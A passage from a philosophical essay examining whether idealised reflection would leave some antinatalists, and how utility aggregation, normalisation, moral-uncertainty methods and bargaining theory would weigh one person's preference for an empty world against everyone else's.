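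The fifth member could choose the route herself beforehand. Letting her choose respects her, but she may have no settled opinion about how to idealise herself. It also exempts her current ideas about good reasoning from the scrutiny that all her other ideas get.

A designer's choice of reflection procedure might decide whether she becomes an antinatalist. On some questions, every reasonable procedure would probably lead to the same conclusion, and it is hard to imagine one that would lead her to approve of torture. But careful people already disagree about whether happiness can make up for somebody else's torment, so there is less reason to expect the procedures to agree about antinatalism.

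### Believing the view and giving everything up for it

The commenter who raised the problem in 2021 was thinking of people who would endorse sacrificing everything for an empty world, which is a stronger position than believing that an empty world is better.

Suppose the fifth member has a daughter, and sincerely judges the empty world to be morally better than the best civilisation on offer by 10 units. Her love for her daughter, her work and her wish to go on living favour that civilisation by 30 units, so overall she prefers it by 20. She is a bit like someone who believes he ought to give most of his income to charity but doesn't really want to. She would be fairly easy to bargain with if her utility function were based on everything she cares about, but not if it were based only on her moral judgements.

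Reflection could change which of these functions is the right one. If she is ashamed of putting her own family first, a procedure that makes her more like the person she wishes she were might remove the 30 units and leave the 10. She would then want the empty world overall, without learning anything new about suffering. If she thinks loving her daughter is part of being a good person, the procedure would keep the 30 units.

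Kosoy doubts that many negative utilitarians would hold to their view under pressure, but giving way under pressure is different from rejecting the view on reflection. People who back down when their own children are at stake have shown that they care about something else more. They may still think their moral judgement was correct, and some may wish they had been stronger.

### Reasons to expect the view to fade

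Most people say they are glad to be alive, and so do many who have lived through terrible things. Michelle Knight, who endured eleven years of captivity and abuse in Cleveland, wrote in her memoir that she saw her life as blessed because she had got out alive. People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, generally report a good quality of life. An antinatalist who thinks such lives are obviously not worth living should take this testimony seriously, since these people know far more about their lives than she does.

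The testimony comes only from captives who got out. They can be glad to have survived without thinking that the later years made up for the captivity, and Benatar can say that a life worth continuing may still not have been worth starting. The main limitation is that the testimony, like Ord's everyday examples, concerns trades within a single life. It is evidence against the claim that nearly all lives go badly, but it has little bearing on the claim that one person's joy can't make up for another's agony.

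Low mood might also distort the weighing. Depression often dulls pleasure, so a depressed person may compare vivid suffering with a faint idea of happiness. If the fifth member is depressed, a good procedure would be to treat her depression and then ask her again.

Another argument appeals to moral uncertainty. Extinction can't be reversed if the antinatalists turn out to be wrong, but if humanity survives, it can still choose to die out later. Suppose the fifth member is 80% sure that she is right. The future is worth −100 if she is right and +100 if she is wrong, and ending humanity now is worth zero. Letting humanity continue forever has an expected value of 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 100 = −60, so she prefers to end it.

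Humanity could also wait a century while people work out the answer. If she is right, the century has a value of −1 and humanity then ends. If she is wrong, humanity continues, for a value of 100. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 100 = 19.2, so waiting is better than ending humanity now, even though she is fairly confident in her view.

That result depends on people stopping if they discovered she was right. With these numbers, waiting is better than ending humanity now only if the chance that they would stop is above about 76%. An antinatalist could reasonably doubt that it is so high, since civilisations tend strongly to continue, and one that had spread to other stars might be impossible to recall. She can add that suffering is irreversible too, at least for the person who suffers it. The argument gives an uncertain antinatalist a good reason to prefer delay if she trusts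 her descendants to stop, but is unlikely to persuade one who doesn't.

### Reasons to expect the view to spread

Benatar thinks people's reports about their own lives are unreliable, and he gives three psychological reasons in *Better Never to Have Been*. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and are too hopeful about the future, a tendency psychologists call the Pollyanna principle. They adapt to misfortune, so someone whose health gets much worse may eventually report being about as satisfied as before. They also judge how well they are doing by comparison with others, so they mostly overlook the bad things that happen to everybody, such as ageing.

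He also points to the discomforts that fill an ordinary day, such as hunger, tiredness, a full bladder and being too hot or too cold. People seldom mention these when asked how their lives are going. He thinks evolution explains the whole pattern, because creatures who noticed how bad their lives were would be less inclined to stay alive and reproduce.

Adaptation seems the weakest part of this case. If a man loses his legs and a year later feels as cheerful as he used to, he isn't mistaken about how he feels. If well-being consists of feelings, his life is as good as it was before. Benatar needs to show either that people misreport their feelings or that well-being is more than feelings. For the second, he argues that human lives also go badly if we count unsatisfied desires, or measure lives against the best we could wish for rather than what humans usually get. But someone can wish for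 a much better life and still think the one she has is good.

The Pollyanna principle is more troubling, because it concerns errors in how people judge their lives. But evidence that people overrate their lives doesn't establish by how much. If someone rates her life at +40 and optimism accounts for 15 of that, her life is still at +25. To get the true figure below zero, Benatar has to rely on his own account of how bad life is, and many readers will trust that account less than their own.

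Reflection might also correct a neglect of extreme suffering. People in agony don't fill in questionnaires about life satisfaction, and everyone else has good reasons not to dwell on that agony. Pain is also hard to imagine when you aren't feeling it. A procedure that made everyone fully aware of the worst things happening would probably make many people more suffering-focused, although full awareness would include the best things too.

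Reflection has moved some people in this direction. Vinding (2022), in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, recalls that he used to be a classical utilitarian and considered the absence of sentient life tragic, but he now argues for giving priority to suffering. His example shows that a thoughtful person can start from the opposite view and end up near the fifth member's, though we can't infer from one person where reflection usually leads.

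### Whether the debunking arguments cancel

Each side can argue that the other would hold its view whether or not that view was true. The antinatalist says that people love life because evolution made them love it, and her critics say that she hates it because she is depressed.

If both explanations work equally well, neither side should be confident. That wouldn't vindicate ordinary opinion, since someone who suspends judgement doesn't believe that the civilisation is better than the empty world. But the explanations aren't quite alike, because an antinatalist can show that she isn't depressed, whereas nobody can show that evolution hasn't influenced them. Still, evolution also shaped the horror of pain that drives suffering-focused views, so she can't use it against her opponents and exempt herself.

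Evolution may even have made pain stronger than pleasure, because an injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas a single meal or mating seldom matters as much. If so, people who find the worst pains worse than the best pleasures are good may be accurately reporting how existing minds work. But this would not be evidence about minds designed to feel joy as intensely as we feel pain, so it supports pessimism about nature more than about every possible future.

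Optimism bias is a reason to doubt the belief "my life is going well", and depression is a reason to doubt the belief "nothing is really enjoyable". Neither belief has much to do with whether a million delighted people can make up for one in torment. Someone who knew exactly how everybody feels would still have to answer that question.

When a procedure idealises people, its result depends on how they react to a debunking argument as well as on whether the argument is sound. One antinatalist who learned that her view began with a depressive episode might drop it at once, while another might reply that the illness made her notice something real. Whether that reply would survive depends again on the kind of reflection the procedure uses.

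### How people weigh happiness against suffering

The best evidence about ordinary opinion comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, nearly all of them Americans recruited online. In one, 474 people read about either a world with a fixed mix of happy and unhappy people or one in which everybody was happy part of the time. Those in the first group imagined 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. They then said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for the world to exist than not.

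The average answer was about 76%. The group who judged a mix of happy and unhappy times within each life gave almost the same answer, 75%. Later experiments varied the intensity of the feelings:

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy |
|---|---|---|
| As if falling in love | As if being tortured | 76% |
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% |
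| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% |
| Mildly happy, at exactly equal intensity | Mildly unhappy, at exactly equal intensity | 62% |

The last row matters because people may think that torture is more intense than falling in love. When Caviola and colleagues told 278 people that the good and bad feelings were equally strong, the average stayed above 50%, so some of the extra weight on suffering seems to be a moral judgement. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, so many people don't give suffering any special weight when the feelings are equally strong.

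The fifth member's own answer would be 100%, so she would find all these averages shockingly low. The typical participant accepted a world in which nearly a quarter of the people feel constantly tortured. With an average of 76%, a minority may agree with her, but most people clearly don't.

Small changes to the question can produce very different answers. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot study in which Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and all but one said that no number of people feeling pleasure would be enough. The sample was small, and refusing to hurt somebody isn't the same as judging a world to be bad. Still, participants whose answers about the button resembled lexical negative utilitarianism might have seemed much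 closer to classical utilitarians if they had been asked for a percentage instead.

Ordinary opinion gives little support to the procreation asymmetry either. In another experiment, 369 people judged the effect of adding one person to a world that was either empty or contained ten billion people in a neutral state, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. For the empty world, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.64 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 2.38, almost equally far from the midpoint. When Caviola and colleagues asked another group for the ideal size of a civilisation in which everyone was unhappy, the median answer was 100 people. The researchers couldn't explain why it wasn't zero, but suggested that participants might value humanity's continued existence for its own sake.

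As the populations being compared grew, participants more strongly preferred a smaller unhappy population to one ten times as large, while their preference for larger happy populations weakened and then reversed. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from such results that ordinary opinion already favours preventing futures with huge numbers of miserable beings. That seems a fair reading, but someone who wants to prevent those futures may still welcome a large and happy one.

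*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* goes further, applying the extra weight on suffering to the World Happiness Report's life evaluations, which come from surveys around the world. The total turns negative. If 60% of people were at +1 and 40% at −1, for example, the total for every 100 people would be +20 with equal weights, zero if suffering counted one and a half times as much, and 60 − 120 = −60 if it counted three times as much.

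The result therefore depends on the weight, and the threefold figure comes from comparing torture with falling in love. There is no obvious reason to apply it to someone who is moderately dissatisfied with her life. The World Happiness Report's 0-to-10 scale also doesn't mark the point below which a life is not worth living, so anyone working out whether the total is positive or negative has to choose that point first.

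### What a little thinking changes

Two of the experiments by Caviola and colleagues compared people told to follow their gut reaction with people told to think long and hard. Participants chose between two populations, one with higher average happiness and the other with higher total happiness. Those told to think hard gave more weight to the total. For instance, some participants compared 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100 with 100,000 people at 70. On a scale where 7 meant a firm preference for the larger population, the average answer was 3.51 in the gut-reaction group and 4.21 in the reflection group. Across all the choices in that experiment, the instruction explained only about 2% of the variation in answers.

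More attention to totals makes a large happy population look better and a large miserable one look worse, so it doesn't clearly support or undermine antinatalism. In the other experiment, reflection made a statistically significant difference only to judgments about happy populations, which is weak evidence that it might lead people away from antinatalism. The evidence is weak because the experiment found no reliable difference between the effects of reflection on judgments about happy and unhappy populations.

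Another result from the same experiment is a reason to be wary of treating these answers as a guide to morality. Participants tended to prefer adding 1,000 miserable people to a world of 1,000 even more miserable ones, because it raised average happiness. They still did so when told to reflect. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, found some of the popular answers inconsistent or implausible and asked what moral philosophers should infer from them. The answers may show people's initial views but not what they would think after noticing such problems. An evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* proposed surveys that prompt more reflection by telling participants about the awkward implications of their answers and then letting them change those answers.

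Judgements about extinction also shift with a little prompting. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, questioned 2,507 people from the British and American public and a group of British students. Participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction, but didn't generally consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped humanity out. They seem to have focused mainly on the immediate deaths and suffering. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when it involved less direct harm or when the question told them to consider the long-term consequences. They also found it uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

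Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, took the results to suggest that more careful reflection might help people overcome biases about extinction. That may be so, but considering the long term is only part of careful reflection, and telling people to do it might make extinction look better if the future they considered was full of torment. Schubert and colleagues found that the quality of the future matters to people. An antinatalist and her opponents can agree that it matters while expecting very different futures.

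### Who holds antinatalist views

In *What's up with anti-natalists?*, Schönegger (2022) found strong associations between antinatalist views and two personality traits, Machiavellianism (cynicism and a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Depression was also independently associated with antinatalist views, and it helped to explain their link with the two traits. A follow-up study found the same pattern.

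This doesn't fit well with the picture of antinatalists as unusually compassionate. But Schönegger studied members of the public, and some people may agree that having children is wrong because they dislike people, not because they pity them. The fifth member bears nobody ill will, and her kind of antinatalist could easily be too rare to affect a general survey. If reflection removes attitudes that people wouldn't want to have, it might remove the cynics' antinatalism and leave hers untouched.

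The findings also don't establish what causes what. Depression might make people antinatalists, or believing that life is bad might make them depressed. Both traits tend to go with depression anyway, according to a review of 31 studies with more than 15,000 participants reported in *Dark traits and depression* (Dolan, 2025). The findings about mood are also mixed. In the experiment that compared torture with falling in love, the amount of happiness people required did not correlate with how happy they were, either at that moment or in general. Low mood may therefore attract people to antinatalism without making them weigh suffering more heavily, or the two sets of questions may measure different things.

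In PsyPost's *Dark triad personality traits are more common among those who believe procreation is morally wrong*, Schönegger warned against generalising from a single study and noted that he hadn't used a validated scale. Schönegger, Maier and Bastos later developed one in *Introduction and validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)*, using four preregistered studies with 1,088 participants. Schönegger and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Brown, which found that optimism about future children reduces support for antinatalism. If that is right, some antinatalists would change their minds if they learned that the future will be better than they expect, though the fifth member would do so only if they learned that it will contain no suffering at all.

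None of these studies took convinced antinatalists through months of argument, with any depression treated and the best case for each side presented, and then asked whether they still held the view. Such an experiment would fall well short of ideal reflection, but it would come much closer than telling people to think hard before they answer a questionnaire.

### One person in eight billion

For many schemes that combine values, it is enough to know whether at least one participant would still be an antinatalist after reflection. The claim that someone would is much weaker than the claim that reflection usually leads to antinatalism, and it is hard to deny given the size of the population.

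Suppose each of eight billion people has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of still holding the view after reflection. The expected number of holdouts is eight, and the chance that there are none is about e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. Each person's chance would have to be below about one in 11.5 billion for a world without holdouts to be more likely than not.

Independence is a large assumption, because good reflection might bring everyone to the same answer. Either everyone or no one would then hold the view, and there would be no disagreement to settle. Suppose someone gives complete agreement a 30% chance and thinks that a population that didn't fully agree would almost certainly include an antinatalist. She should then put the chance of a mixed population at about 70%. She can avoid the problem only by believing that agreement would be complete, since even if reflection persuaded all but one person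 in a hundred million, about 80 people worldwide would still disagree.

Current surveys can't measure a view this rare. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues required participants to accept that lives above zero on the happiness scale are worth living, and 16 of the 613 people they recruited didn't. A few may have been committed pessimists, but others had probably misread the question, since 159 of 622 people in a similar experiment gave the wrong answer when asked what zero meant.

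Fewer people would sacrifice everything for an empty world than would merely rank it first. If one in a million people kept that ranking after reflection, and one in a thousand of those put it above everything else, there would be eight of them on Earth. These numbers are invented, but if each person's chance is independent, the estimate of eight would have to be more than eight times too high before zero became the most likely number. A designer who looked hard enough could probably find some form of reflection under which nobody kept the view, but the designer's own opinion of antinatalism would have guided the search.

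## Adding up utilities when one party prefers an empty world

The simplest way to combine people's values is to express each person's preferences in numbers and add the numbers up. If eight people out of eight billion prefer an empty world, the others' small gains should easily outweigh those eight losses, provided each loss isn't hundreds of millions of times larger than each gain. But people's preferences alone don't tell us how to compare one person's loss with another's gain.

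### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. He started from four conditions, taken from Jacob Marschak, for choosing consistently among prospects. A prospect is either a definite outcome or a gamble over several outcomes.

1. Complete ordering: a person can rank all prospects.
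2. Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
3. Variety: there are at least four prospects, no two of them equally good.
4. Substitution: replacing one part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble equally good.

Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function and ranks gambles by their expected utility. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group ranks gambles this way, and that the group does too. He connected the members' rankings to the group's with a rule called Pareto indifference, under which the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is.

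The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In the form that Mongin (1994) gives,

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights, and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

To see why, suppose future A gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, future B gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, and future C gives each of them ½. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between C and a coin toss between A and B, since both options give them an expected utility of ½. By Pareto indifference, the group is indifferent too, so C's value to the group lies exactly halfway between the values of A and B. The group can't give C extra value for treating Ann and Bob equally. The same reasoning applies to every other gamble, and only a weighted sum fits all of them.

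Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that Amartya Sen considered the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics. One reason to doubt its relevance is that utility in this sense isn't the same as well-being. This difference matters less to a group that wants to combine preferences anyway.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Pareto indifference would even allow a negative weight, which would make the group count a person's gains against an option. Harsanyi noted that ruling this out takes a further postulate. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, points out that a group can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome by maximising a sum of its members' utilities, if it scales those utilities in the right way. The civilisation and the empty world are both Pareto-optimal, so even with positive weights, Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with choosing either.

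Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't cover populations of varying size. Harsanyi observed that the sum and the average of people's utilities produce the same ranking, but this is true only if the number of people stays the same. The number is fixed if we count the people making the decision, so the theorem applies. But if we count everyone who would exist in each future, the empty world has a sum of zero and no average.

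Harsanyi distinguished people's subjective preferences, which go into the sum, from their ethical preferences. A person finds her ethical preferences by imagining that she has an equal chance of being any member of society, with that member's tastes. The fifth member's preference for an empty world looks more like an ethical preference than a subjective one, but she can't arrive at it this way, because an empty world has no members for her to be. A group that adds up moral rankings like hers is using Harsanyi's mathematics for something he didn't quite intend. But he allowed the sum to use the preferences people would have with perfect information and careful thought, which leaves room for reflective endorsement.

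### A thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people have to choose between letting the world continue and painlessly ending it. Compared with ending it, continuing is better by 1 unit of utility for each of 999 people and worse by M units for the other person. With equal weights, the net gain from continuing is 999 − M, which is 989 if M is 10 and −4,001 if M is 5,000.

The dissenter's preferences don't determine which set of numbers is right. If we multiply all her utilities by 500, she still ranks every outcome and every gamble exactly as before, so both sets describe her equally well. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that Alice's and Bob's utility functions alone can't make it true that Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka.

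So the group has to choose a scale. Using the numbers people report is also a choice of scale, and a bad one, because everyone has a reason to exaggerate. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds that no way of rescaling is immune to lying unless it makes someone a dictator.

Harsanyi thought we could often use evidence to compare people's satisfaction. On his view, if two people don't differ in any observable way, we have no reason to assume that one gets more satisfaction from the same things. This is sensible when a government is dividing up income, but it helps less here, because the dissenter visibly differs from everyone else in what she values, and her objection to the civilisation isn't about her own satisfaction.

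One common solution is range normalisation, which gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Continuing is then worth 1 to each of the 999 and ending the world is worth 1 to the dissenter, so continuing wins 999 to 1. With only two options, this is equivalent to a majority vote, so the result would be the same if the 999 barely cared and she cared desperately.

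### Range and variance

With more options, different ways of rescaling can disagree. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to rescale each person's utilities to have the same variance, which measures how far the utilities are spread around their average. They developed the method mainly for comparing moral theories, and want theories that a person finds equally plausible to have an "equal say". They think the method is relevant to comparing people too.

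They argue that range normalisation gives absolutists too much say. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence (confidence) in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the first theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the second, so even her 1% credence is enough to forbid it.

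Variance normalisation shrinks the gap between "forbidden" and "permitted" if there are plenty of options on both sides. MacAskill and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for it. If we plot a theory's values for n options as a point in n-dimensional space, its distance from the nearest theory that values all options equally is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Equalising variance therefore makes this distance the same for every theory. They acknowledge that other distance measures would favour range normalisation or a third method.

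Rescaling everyone's utilities to a standard deviation of 1 can increase a lone antinatalist's influence, though it might seem a good way to restrain her. Suppose she values only the complete absence of suffering, so a future is worth 1 to her if nobody suffers in it and 0 otherwise. Each of the other 999 people has utilities spread evenly across the possible futures, from the empty world at the bottom to the best civilisation, which contains some suffering, at the top. If a proportion p of all futures are free of suffering, her standard deviation before rescaling is √(p(1 − p)). After rescaling, the gap between the empty world and the best civilisation is 1/√(p(1 − p)) for her and about 3.46 for each of the others.

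| Share of futures without suffering | Her gap | Combined gap of the other 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 3,461 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 3,461 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3,461 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 3,461 |

The antinatalist has less say than anyone else if half of all futures satisfy her, but she outweighs everyone else combined if fewer than about one in 12 million do. Under range normalisation, the others would outweigh her 999 to 1 in both cases.

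The calculation uses broad normalisation, which compares utilities across all the options that might ever come up, whereas narrow normalisation uses only the options currently available. With just the two futures available, narrow variance normalisation would also produce a 999-to-1 majority.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer broad normalisation. They show that narrow normalisation can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A, and that it prevents a theory from treating some decisions as more important than others. But Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that MacAskill and his co-authors chose narrow normalisation in a 2020 book, partly because it is easier to use.

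The broad kind needs a measure over all possible options, and here the choice of measure could decide the outcome. The empty world could count as one future, or every arrangement of lifeless planets could count as a separate one. The dissenter doesn't care which arrangement she gets, but how they are counted might determine whether she has a thousandth of the influence or most of it.

### When no number will do

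That dissenter, however extreme, has an ordinary utility function. So does an absolute negative utilitarian, whose utility is minus the amount of suffering. It is harder to define one for someone who also cares about happiness but gives suffering lexical priority.

Suppose such a person compares three futures: a happy civilisation without suffering, an empty world, and a civilisation that includes some torment. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. Continuity requires some gamble between the two civilisations to be exactly as good to her as the empty world. But she prefers the empty world to any gamble that carries a chance of torment, however small. Without that chance, she is certain to get the happy civilisation, which she prefers to the empty world. No probability makes her indifferent, so her preferences violate continuity and no ordinary utility function can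 represent them.

Harsanyi called continuity "almost trivial", and most preferences do satisfy it. People who say that nothing matters more than their lives still risk them by crossing busy roads to buy a newspaper. An antinatalist with lexical priorities would not accept even a tiny risk to their top priority for the sake of a lesser one.

Assigning torment a large finite loss would still misrepresent her preferences. Say the happy civilisation is worth 1 to her, the empty world 0 and the civilisation with torment −999. A gamble with a 1-in-2,000 chance of torment and otherwise a happy civilisation is then worth (1,999 × 1 − 999)/2,000 = 0.5. These numbers imply that she would choose the gamble over the empty world, which she would never do. With a loss of a trillion, the same mistake would occur at smaller probabilities of torment.

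If we make her loss infinite, the sum for continuing is 999 minus infinity, and she decides the outcome even if eight billion people vote against her. An infinite loss also misrepresents her preferences, because a 1% chance of torment and a 99% chance both come out as minus infinity, although she would much rather face the 1% chance. If another participant had an infinite preference for the civilisation, the sum would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

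A better solution is to stop representing each person's preferences with a single number. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem that needs neither continuity nor a complete ranking. Their version can represent a person's preferences with lists of numbers compared in order, much as lexical total utilitarianism compares pairs. For the antinatalist, the first entry could be minus the amount of suffering and the second the amount of happiness. With a finite population and suitable Pareto conditions, the group's ranking still comes from adding up everyone's lists.

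We then have to decide where the other people's utilities go in her list. Let U be the total utility of the other 999, S the suffering in a future, H its happiness and w a positive weight. The Pareto conditions allow at least these three rankings for the group:

| Compared first | Used to break ties | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|
| −S | U + H | The antinatalist |
| U − wS | H | Depends on w |
| U | −S, then H | The other 999 |

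Under the middle ranking, the group can represent her accurately without letting her decide everything. She gives suffering infinite weight compared with the other things *she* values, and the ranking preserves this because H only breaks ties. This doesn't determine how her strongest concern compares with other people's, so the group can give that concern a finite weight without pretending that she would accept a small risk of torment for a happy civilisation.

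She will object that this gets her view wrong, since she believes suffering matters infinitely more than everyone's happiness, including that of the 999. That is a moral claim about how the group should decide. The 999 reject it, and her priorities don't commit them to adopting it. But the group still has to choose w, which raises the same problem as choosing M.

### One person who isn't sure

The same arithmetic applies to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories replace the 1,000 people, and her credences replace the weights. For each option, she multiplies its value under each theory by her credence in that theory, adds the results and chooses the option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend this rule for cases where the theories' values are comparable.

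Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, object to the alternative of following whichever theory seems most likely. Someone might give even that theory only 10% credence, and following it could then lead her to choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another.

Taking expected values avoids this, but a theory with high enough stakes can dominate the others. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism. She puts the rest of her credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If both theories put the same value on saving a life, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

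Greaves and Ord show a similar effect for the future of humanity. They compare several theories of population ethics, including the Total View, which adds up everyone's well-being, the Average View, and views on which only existing people count. As the number of possible future people grows, the stakes grow without limit under the Total View but stay limited under the theories that disagree with it. If the future is large enough, the Total View therefore outweighs them, however little credence a person gives it.

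In one of their calculations, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. By giving up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being, the present generation could reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. This loses the equivalent of seven million lives and saves the equivalent of 700 million. The Total View therefore supports the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view concerned only with existing people opposes it. A credence in the Total View about 1% as large as the credence in its rival would be enough to favor the sacrifice. In a similar calculation about settling other planets, one part in 100 million would be enough.

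Strictly, the dominant theory may be a critical-level theory, which counts a new life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some level. Someone with 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a theory with a critical level of 10 should act as if she had 50% credence in a theory with a critical level of 2. If the combined critical level were high enough and future lives were mediocre, the large number of those lives would count in favour of extinction.

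Greaves and Ord don't consider any suffering-focused theories, but they say that a theory can avoid being overpowered only if its preference for risking extinction grows without limit as the future population grows. They doubt that any serious candidate meets this condition. Absolute negative utilitarianism meets it if more people mean more suffering. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, likewise points out that the Total View isn't the only unbounded view, and considers asymmetric ones.

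Suppose each future person would have 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and both theories measure suffering on the same scale. Each person is then worth +8 on the Total View and −2 on absolute negative utilitarianism. Someone who splits her credence between the two, with p in the Total View, assigns each person an expected value of 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2. She favours survival if p is above 20%, whether the future holds a billion people or 10^28. Adding people multiplies the total value on both theories by the same factor, so a larger future no longer tips the balance towards the Total View.

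If the suffering-focused theory is lexical, it can reverse the result. Greaves and Ord set aside theories that don't assign ordinary numerical values, but they mention that a theory with an infinite difference at stake outweighs finite rivals at any credence above zero. If humanity's survival is expected to increase suffering, a one-in-a-billion credence in lexical negative utilitarianism would therefore outweigh near-certainty in the Total View, even though the Total View has more at stake than its finite rivals.

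But the uncertain person should also give some credence to opposing lexical theories, such as the theory that a single very good life outweighs any number of slightly bad ones. The result then depends again on her credences, and also on how she compares one theory's highest priority with another's.

Many people would rather give up the method than let a one-in-a-billion credence decide the fate of humanity. Greaves and Ord discuss this reaction using Nick Bostrom's story of an unarmed mugger who asks for your wallet and promises any finite reward you name. If you think there is even the slightest chance he is telling the truth, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the better choice in expected value. They accept that such cases may show something wrong with expected value when probabilities are tiny and stakes enormous. They consider their own results closer to the case for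 buying home insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the Total View or something close to it.

The comparison with Pascal's mugger fits lexical suffering-focused theories better, since they would dominate at any credence above zero. Someone moved by the arguments for a threshold might give such a theory 5% credence, which isn't negligible. But if she changed the method to stop tiny credences from dominating, such as by capping the stakes of any theory, this theory would be weighted at only 5%.

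Normalising the theories is one way to do that. Mogensen explains that, under narrow variance normalisation, every theory has the same amount at stake in a choice between two options. So neither the Total View nor a theory with enormous but finite stakes can outweigh its rivals by the size of its stakes. Somebody with 99.9% of her credence in theories that favour survival would choose survival, just as the 1,000 people did.

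The case for equalising is weaker for moral theories than for people, because only people can complain of unfair treatment when their preferences count for less than their neighbours'. If a theory implies that extinction matters enormously, shrinking its stakes to match those of other theories may misstate it. Some philosophers would instead have imaginary delegates bargain on behalf of each theory.

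### A minority that happens to be right

If the 1,000 people rescale their utilities to run from 0 to 1 and choose between the two futures, the dissenter can't override the other 999, even if she is right. The sum doesn't measure whether a preference rests on a good argument, so 999 careless people outweigh one careful person by the same margin as 999 careful people would.

The error could be very harmful because only people alive now take part, as in Yudkowsky's and Kosoy's proposals. The dissenter may be the only participant who puts future victims of torment first. If she loses 999 to 1, it may look as though the interests of 999 people outweighed those of one, even though ten billion tormented people might have sided with her.

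Raw sums protect the dissenter better, because an intense minority can outweigh a mild majority. But M measures how strongly she feels, and a fanatic with a worthless cause may feel just as strongly. The group could give more weight to people who have thought carefully, which Harsanyi's theorem permits, but somebody would have to judge who those people are. Harsanyi later wanted to exclude antisocial preferences from the sum, which would protect the majority from malice but would not help a dissenter who was right.

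She has a better chance if the others are uncertain. Suppose each of the 999 has 95% credence that continuing is worth +1 and 5% credence in her view, on which it is worth −k. If their preferences reflect this uncertainty, continuing is worth 0.95 − 0.05k to each of them, which is positive only if k is below 19. They still vote to continue at k = 10, but at k = 30 they all vote with her, even though each is 95% sure she is wrong.

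## Bargaining when one party prefers extinction

Adding up utilities requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine how much a lone antinatalist counts. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, doesn't need a common scale. It starts from what would happen if the parties failed to agree, and considers only agreements that leave nobody worse off than that. Every party therefore has a veto, including one who prefers extinction.

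### How a bargain works

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach together, including by lottery. The fallback outcome is what happens if they don't agree. An agreement is individually rational if every party likes it at least as much as the fallback.

Many agreements usually pass this test, so the theory also has to select one. In 1950, John Nash proposed maximising the product of the parties' gains. If uᵢ is party i's utility from an agreement and dᵢ is its utility from the fallback, the Nash solution is the individually rational agreement with the largest value of

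(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed comparing each party's gain with the most it could hope for. Let mᵢ be the highest utility party i gets from any agreement that everyone would accept. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, all parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and that fraction is as high as possible:

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) = … = (uₙ − dₙ)/(mₙ − dₙ)

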